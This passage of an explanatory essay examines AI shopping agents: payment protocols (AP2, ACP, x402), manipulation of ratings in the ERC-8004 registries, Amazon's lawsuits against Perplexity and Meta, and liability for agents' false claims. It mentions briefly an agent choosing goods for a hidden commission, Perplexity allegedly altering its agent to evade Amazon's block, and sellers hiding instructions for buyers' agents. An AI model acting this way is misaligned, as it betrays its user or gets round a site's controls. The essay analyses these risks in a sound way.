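This is good evidence that the student set the limits, that her agent stayed within them, and that the shop offered this laptop at this price. It also makes it harder for a fraudulent buyer to claim spending authority it lacks. It doesn't show that her agent chose well. An agent that picked the laptop because the seller paid the agent's developer a commission would pass every check, as long as the laptop fitted her limits.

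AP2 doesn't verify product claims either. Developers can add new kinds of limit, so the student could require a battery health of at least 85%. The shop's software would compare that minimum with the battery figure in the order. If the refurbisher typed 92% for a battery that is really at 61%, the order would pass.

The refurbisher has now signed the false figure, though, so it would have trouble denying later that it made the claim. A figure its agent only mentioned in a chat would have no signature. A buyer's agent should therefore ask the shop to put every claim it relies on into the order, and treat a refusal as a warning. A signed claim could still be false, but lying would be riskier for the shop.

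AP2 forbids a shopping agent from offering the same open mandate for a second order until the first shop has rejected it. This should stop the agent from buying two laptops on a mandate for one, but the rule depends on the agent's compliance, and AP2 itself treats the agent as a potential attacker. To be safe, the company releasing the money would have to keep track of used mandates.

### Tokens, stablecoins and approved agents

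OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) gives the shop a limited payment token. The sample request in ACP's *Delegate payment* allows one charge of up to $100, by one named shop, for one checkout session, before a set expiry time, so a thief couldn't do much with the token. A request must also include at least one fraud-risk signal. The token shows that the shop may charge the card, but its spending limits don't describe the goods.

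The shop remains the merchant of record, meaning it legally makes the sale and answers for disputed charges. It still controls how it presents its products, so its listing is no more reliable than on its own website.

ACP had a slow start. Eco reports in *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained* that OpenAI retired ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, the first big service to use ACP, in March 2026. Only about a dozen Shopify merchants had adopted it. The protocol remained in development after that, and Stripe lists a version from April 2026 as the latest. Forter found in November that most agents still buy by filling in ordinary web forms, so the typical agent purchase probably leaves no signed mandate.

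A third protocol, x402, suits small purchases between programs. Suppose the student's agent wants a five-cent report on the laptop's repair history. It requests the report, and the server replies with a price. The agent sends a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token meant to stay worth a dollar), and the server sends the report after verifying the payment. The payment appears on a public ledger, so anyone can confirm that it was made, but not that the report is genuine. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly distinguishes x402, which helps an agent pay, from registries that help it decide whom to trust.

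The card networks aim first to help shops tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests and the shop checks the signature against a list of known keys. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records what the customer asked for, so a shop or bank can compare it with what the agent bought. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* describes such schemes as live or in the late stages of standardisation, and warns that the guidance may change.

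Nearly all of this effort has gone into proving things about the buyer. That makes commercial sense, because the protocols work only if shops and payment companies adopt them, and those businesses lose money to stolen cards. The student needs proof about the seller, and so far these tools give her at most a signed copy of what the seller claimed.

### Who bears a disputed charge

AP2 leaves disputes for others to resolve, and its signed records serve only as evidence. Under ACP, merchants process payments as they would for any other digital transaction, and OpenAI isn't the merchant of record. The usual card network rules and consumer law therefore decide most disputes over card purchases.

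| The student's complaint | Most useful evidence | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "I never authorised this" | Signed mandate, or its absence | The shop or the card issuer, depending on how they verified the payment |
| "My agent misread what I wanted" | The limits she signed | The student, unless she has a right to return the laptop |
| "It never arrived" | Delivery record | The shop |
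| "The battery isn't as described" | Signed order and a test on arrival | The shop |

If the student had paid through x402, she would have no card issuer to ask for a refund. She would get her money back only if the seller chose to return it, a court made the seller return it, or some other service had held the payment. This matters much more for a $560 laptop than for a five-cent report.

The case in the second row is likely to cause the most arguments. A mandate for "laptop, up to $600" covers many bad laptops. The more freedom the student gives her agent, the harder it is for her to show that it went beyond her instructions. Mandates may therefore help shops win disputes they would otherwise have lost to a customer who truthfully said she didn't want the item.

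### A public registry of agents

Agents that meet outside any marketplace need another way to learn about each other. ERC-8004, a proposed standard that has been running since January 2026, defines three registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it. The reputation registry collects ratings. The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, such as a validator repeating the task with a deposit at stake.

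The validation registry would be the most useful of the three registries for testing claims. But nobody had yet launched it on any of the three blockchains studied in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which collected every registration and rating on them up to 13 May 2026.

Almost anyone can leave a rating. The registry blocks an agent's registered owner and operators from rating it, but reviewers don't have to register, post a deposit or show that they have dealt with the agent. An owner can therefore rate their own agent from a second wallet. Xiong and colleagues found that the median fee for submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. At that fee, a thousand fake ratings on Base would cost about $2.70. The sellers who recruited fake reviewers on Facebook had to refund the price of a product for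 each review.

A single rating can be enough, because the registry accepts almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to τ. An agent with 100 ratings averaging 95 falls to an average of 20 if somebody submits −7,480. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would bring the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, down to zero.

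Any sensible buyer's agent would discard such a number, and the standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings. Using the median would also help, because the attacker would then need more fake ratings than there are real ones. But for the most-rated agent, 1,553 fake ratings would still cost only about $4 at Base's prices and $85 at Ethereum's.

The standard instead expects buyers to choose which reviewers to count, perhaps using services that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that those services don't exist yet. Sorting ratings by topic doesn't solve the problem either, because no one has set a standard scale. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, hundreds of the entries recorded as ratings were revenue figures.

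Each identity is also a token that its owner can transfer. The ratings belong to the identity, so a dishonest seller could buy a well-rated agent and use its name. The registry clears the old payment address when an identity is transferred, and a careful customer could check for recent transfers. Still, buying an identity is a more direct way to buy a reputation than the one eBay sellers found.

### How much of the registry is real

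Most of the more than 170,000 agents registered in under four months are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of registered agents never had a link to a descriptive file. Only 3% had both a valid file and at least one declared service, compared with 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little activity.

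The ratings are in worse shape.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A flag doesn't prove fraud. Some ratings record whether an agent is online or how fast it responds, and an honest monitoring service might submit thousands of those from a few wallets. But the registry still gives buyers very few independent opinions. *AgentValve* (2026), citing the same research, notes that more than 98% of ratings include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some of those ratings may come from real customers who didn't attach proof, but readers can't tell which.

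Requiring proof of payment would be of limited help against fake ratings, because a fraudster can pay its own shop from a second wallet. Ramji and colleagues designed their rating system to discount such payments.

### Agent IDs, deposits and their costs

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, software version, permitted tasks, spending authority and record of past behaviour, rather than being only a name or wallet address. Such an ID would make it much harder for a seller to escape a bad history. Buyers could also see when a firm had switched its agent to a different model, in which case the old ratings might no longer apply.

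The same ID would be a privacy problem for the student. If her agent shows one permanent identity everywhere, shops can connect the laptop search to her other purchases and perhaps work out that she has an exam next week. AP2 reduces this risk by requiring agents to reveal only the limits that each check needs. Her $600 maximum can go in the payment mandate, which her payment company checks, and the shop doesn't have to see it. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a shop that also ran the payment service might learn the maximum, reject the order, and quote a higher price.

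A business that sells laptops has a weaker claim to anonymity than a person who buys one, and in many places it already has to give customers its name and address. The buyer could use a different name at each marketplace, as Friedman and Resnick proposed, with their payment company confirming that each name belongs to a real account. A marketplace could then ban the buyer for false refund claims without letting shops track them across the internet.

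*AgentValve* instead limits what fake identities can achieve. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to each other, and a stranger can draw only on trust that reaches it through these links. Suppose honest agents have extended a total of $300 to a fraudster's group of accounts. The fraudster can add a thousand accounts that all vouch for each other for millions, but the group still can't draw more than $300 from honest agents. The weakness is that an honest newcomer without links gets $0 of trust, the same as a new fake account.

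A deposit lets newcomers enter the market, but like an identity fee it burdens small sellers most. If each seller must keep $500 on deposit for a year and borrows the money at 10%, the deposit costs $50 in interest. That adds 5 cents per laptop for a firm that sells a thousand, and $50 for a student who sells one. Marketplaces could scale the deposit to the value of the goods on sale, which would also stop a fraudster from depositing $500 and then taking $50,000 in orders.

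### Must an agent identify itself to a shop?

Shops don't have to deal with agents. Walmart built a gateway for Meta's agent, Muse, while Amazon has tried to keep outside agents away. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity has become the main legal test of whether it can block them.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's own account. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and its complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November.

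A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had agreed. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction on 4 August. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the federal law against hacking. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had ruled on how that law applies to AI agents.

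The reasoning depends on how the software works. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a passage describing how the assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. The result might differ for an agent that ran entirely on its maker's servers.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The courts have still not settled whether a shopping agent has to announce itself.

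Amazon also began blocking Muse that weekend, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Amazon reasonably argues that a shop that can't tell agents from people can't set sensible limits on orders or work out what went wrong when an agent misbehaves. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should be open with restaurants and respect a refusal.

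But Comet was using customers' own accounts, so Amazon knew whose money it was spending. Perplexity allegedly hid only that software was doing the clicking. Amazon could use that information to protect customers, or to push them towards Rufus, its own assistant. Amazon told Business Insider that outside agents bypass its personalised pages, which is as much a commercial complaint as a safety one. The Ninth Circuit worried that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

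Blocking every agent that identifies itself also rewards agents that imitate people, because they can still make purchases. Shops that want agents to identify themselves have to offer something in return, such as a reliable checkout or at least equal prices. Otherwise, they will need to catch disguised agents often enough to make hiding pointless. Perplexity allegedly got around a block within 24 hours, which suggests that this is difficult.

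Amazon tells Muse's users in a pop-up that the agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". So a shopper could be the one in breach of contract, even if her agent's maker decided how it behaves.

### When an agent's words bind its principal

American law has long allowed software to make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state adopted after 1999, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. The uniform act's official comments describe such software as a tool and state that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

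They had simple programs in mind, but a language model can promise a discount its owner never considered. A court may then have to decide whether the customer could reasonably have believed the offer. A quote of $560 for a $600 laptop is easy to believe, but a quote of $1 isn't, especially if the buyer spent an hour persuading the seller's agent to offer it.

Under the uniform act, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software, such as ordering ten laptops instead of one, can sometimes cancel if the software gave no chance to correct it. But this provision covers errors by an individual, so the student may not be able to use it if her agent mistakenly orders ten laptops from the refurbisher's agent.

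Older rules cover false product claims. In most of the United States, a factual description that forms part of the deal creates an express warranty, and the buyer doesn't have to show that the seller lied. "92% battery health" is such a description, whereas "stunning performance" is only an opinion. This rule works well for language-model agents because the refurbisher is liable whether its agent lied, copied the wrong number or made one up.

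The best-known case about a chatbot's false statement is Canada's *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. A man booking flights after his grandmother died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, and he kept a screenshot of the answer. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

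Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

This was a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a person talking to a chatbot. The tribunal saw no reason he should have checked one part of the website against another. A court might expect more of a shopping agent that can read the linked page in a second. If so, better agents would make it harder for their owners to show that they reasonably relied on a false statement, and sellers could protect themselves with contradictory small print. Courts could avoid this by holding the seller to the specific claim whenever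 its statements conflict.

Shops may add a notice that their agent can make mistakes. It would be odd if that were enough to avoid liability, since buyers' agents would then have to ignore everything a seller's agent told them.

### Fake reviews and consumer law in Europe

A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or used the product, including reviews written by AI. The maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per violation. If a fake review is worth $20 to a seller, the maximum penalty deters the seller when the chance of paying it is above about one in 2,500.

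Penalties require some degree of knowledge, however, so a firm might prefer not to know how its marketing agent gets good reviews. The rule also concerns reviews by consumers or people posing as consumers, so a rating that one software agent gives another in a blockchain registry may fall outside it.

European law covers misleading claims more broadly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders, and anyone acting on their behalf, from using false product information, misleading omissions and fake reviews. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has similar prohibitions, and since April 2025 the country's competition authority has been able to fine firms up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. None of these rules exempts claims written by a language model.

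Consumer protection laws assume that a person reads the claim. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive generally asks how a practice would affect the average consumer. But if a seller hides instructions on a page for a buyer's agent, the buyer never sees them. A regulator could argue that the seller misled the buyer through the agent, which seems the natural reading, but the average consumer is a poor standard for judging what would fool a language model. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, but it doesn't require an agent to identify itself to another agent.

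Ordinary return rights could matter more than any of this for the student's laptop. A consumer who buys online from a business in the EU or UK can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. If her agent tested the battery on arrival and found it worse than described, she could return the laptop without proving that anyone had lied. American law has no general equivalent, so in the US she would depend on the shop's policy, the warranty or her card company.

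The EU has also rewritten its product liability law to cover software, starting with products sold from 9 December 2026. The law applies to injuries and to damage to property or data, such as damage from a battery that catches fire, but not to the money someone loses by overpaying for a laptop. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to claim for harm caused by AI, so someone whose own shopping agent gave bad advice still has to rely on national law and the agent's terms of service.

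### Sellers that nobody can find

Liability doesn't help the student if she can't find out who sold her the laptop. A blockchain registry may show a wallet and a made-up name. A registered company is easier to trace, but she can't collect a court judgment from it if it has no money.

Marketplaces fill some of this gap. The EU's Digital Services Act makes most online marketplaces collect traders' names, addresses and payment details before letting them sell. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act requires similar checks for sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year. A fraudster with many accounts could keep each below 200 sales and, at $500 an item, still take in almost $100,000 per account. Only sales of new or unused goods count toward the threshold, so a refurbisher might never reach it.

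Neither law helps when two agents trade without a marketplace. Tracing a seller abroad is also slow and expensive, and few people would do it for a worn battery.

### How liability changes the gain from a lie

Suppose the refurbisher earns an extra $80 by describing a worn battery as new. If the student gets a refund, the refurbisher loses the $80 and another $40 in postage and dispute fees, or $120 altogether. Lying is profitable if fewer than two-thirds of buyers get refunds. Without the $40, lying would be profitable unless every buyer got a refund, so a law that only makes sellers give back what they gained is a weak deterrent.

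To get a refund, a buyer has to notice the fault, complain, win the dispute and collect the money. The percentages below are invented to illustrate where the deterrent comes from.

| Situation | Notice | Complain | Win | Collect | Buyers refunded | Seller's expected gain per lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, traceable shop | 80% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 34% | $39 |
| Agents, traceable shop | 95% | 95% | 90% | 95% | 77% | −$13 |
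| Agents, shop hard to trace | 95% | 95% | 90% | 50% | 41% | $31 |
| Agents, seller has vanished | 95% | 95% | 90% | 0% | 0% | $80 |

Agents could make existing law much more effective, even if they are no better than people at spotting a lie before buying, because they can test every battery and won't give up halfway through a claim form. A signed order should also help them win claims. But the same agents could send false complaints just as persistently, and shops would respond by demanding more evidence, which would make honest buyers less likely to win.

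The results in the last two rows depend almost entirely on whether the buyer can collect. A marketplace or payment company could make collection nearly certain by holding the seller's money until the buyer's agent has tested the laptop. About 81% of buyers would then get refunds, and each lie would cost the refurbisher about $17, even if nobody learned its real name.
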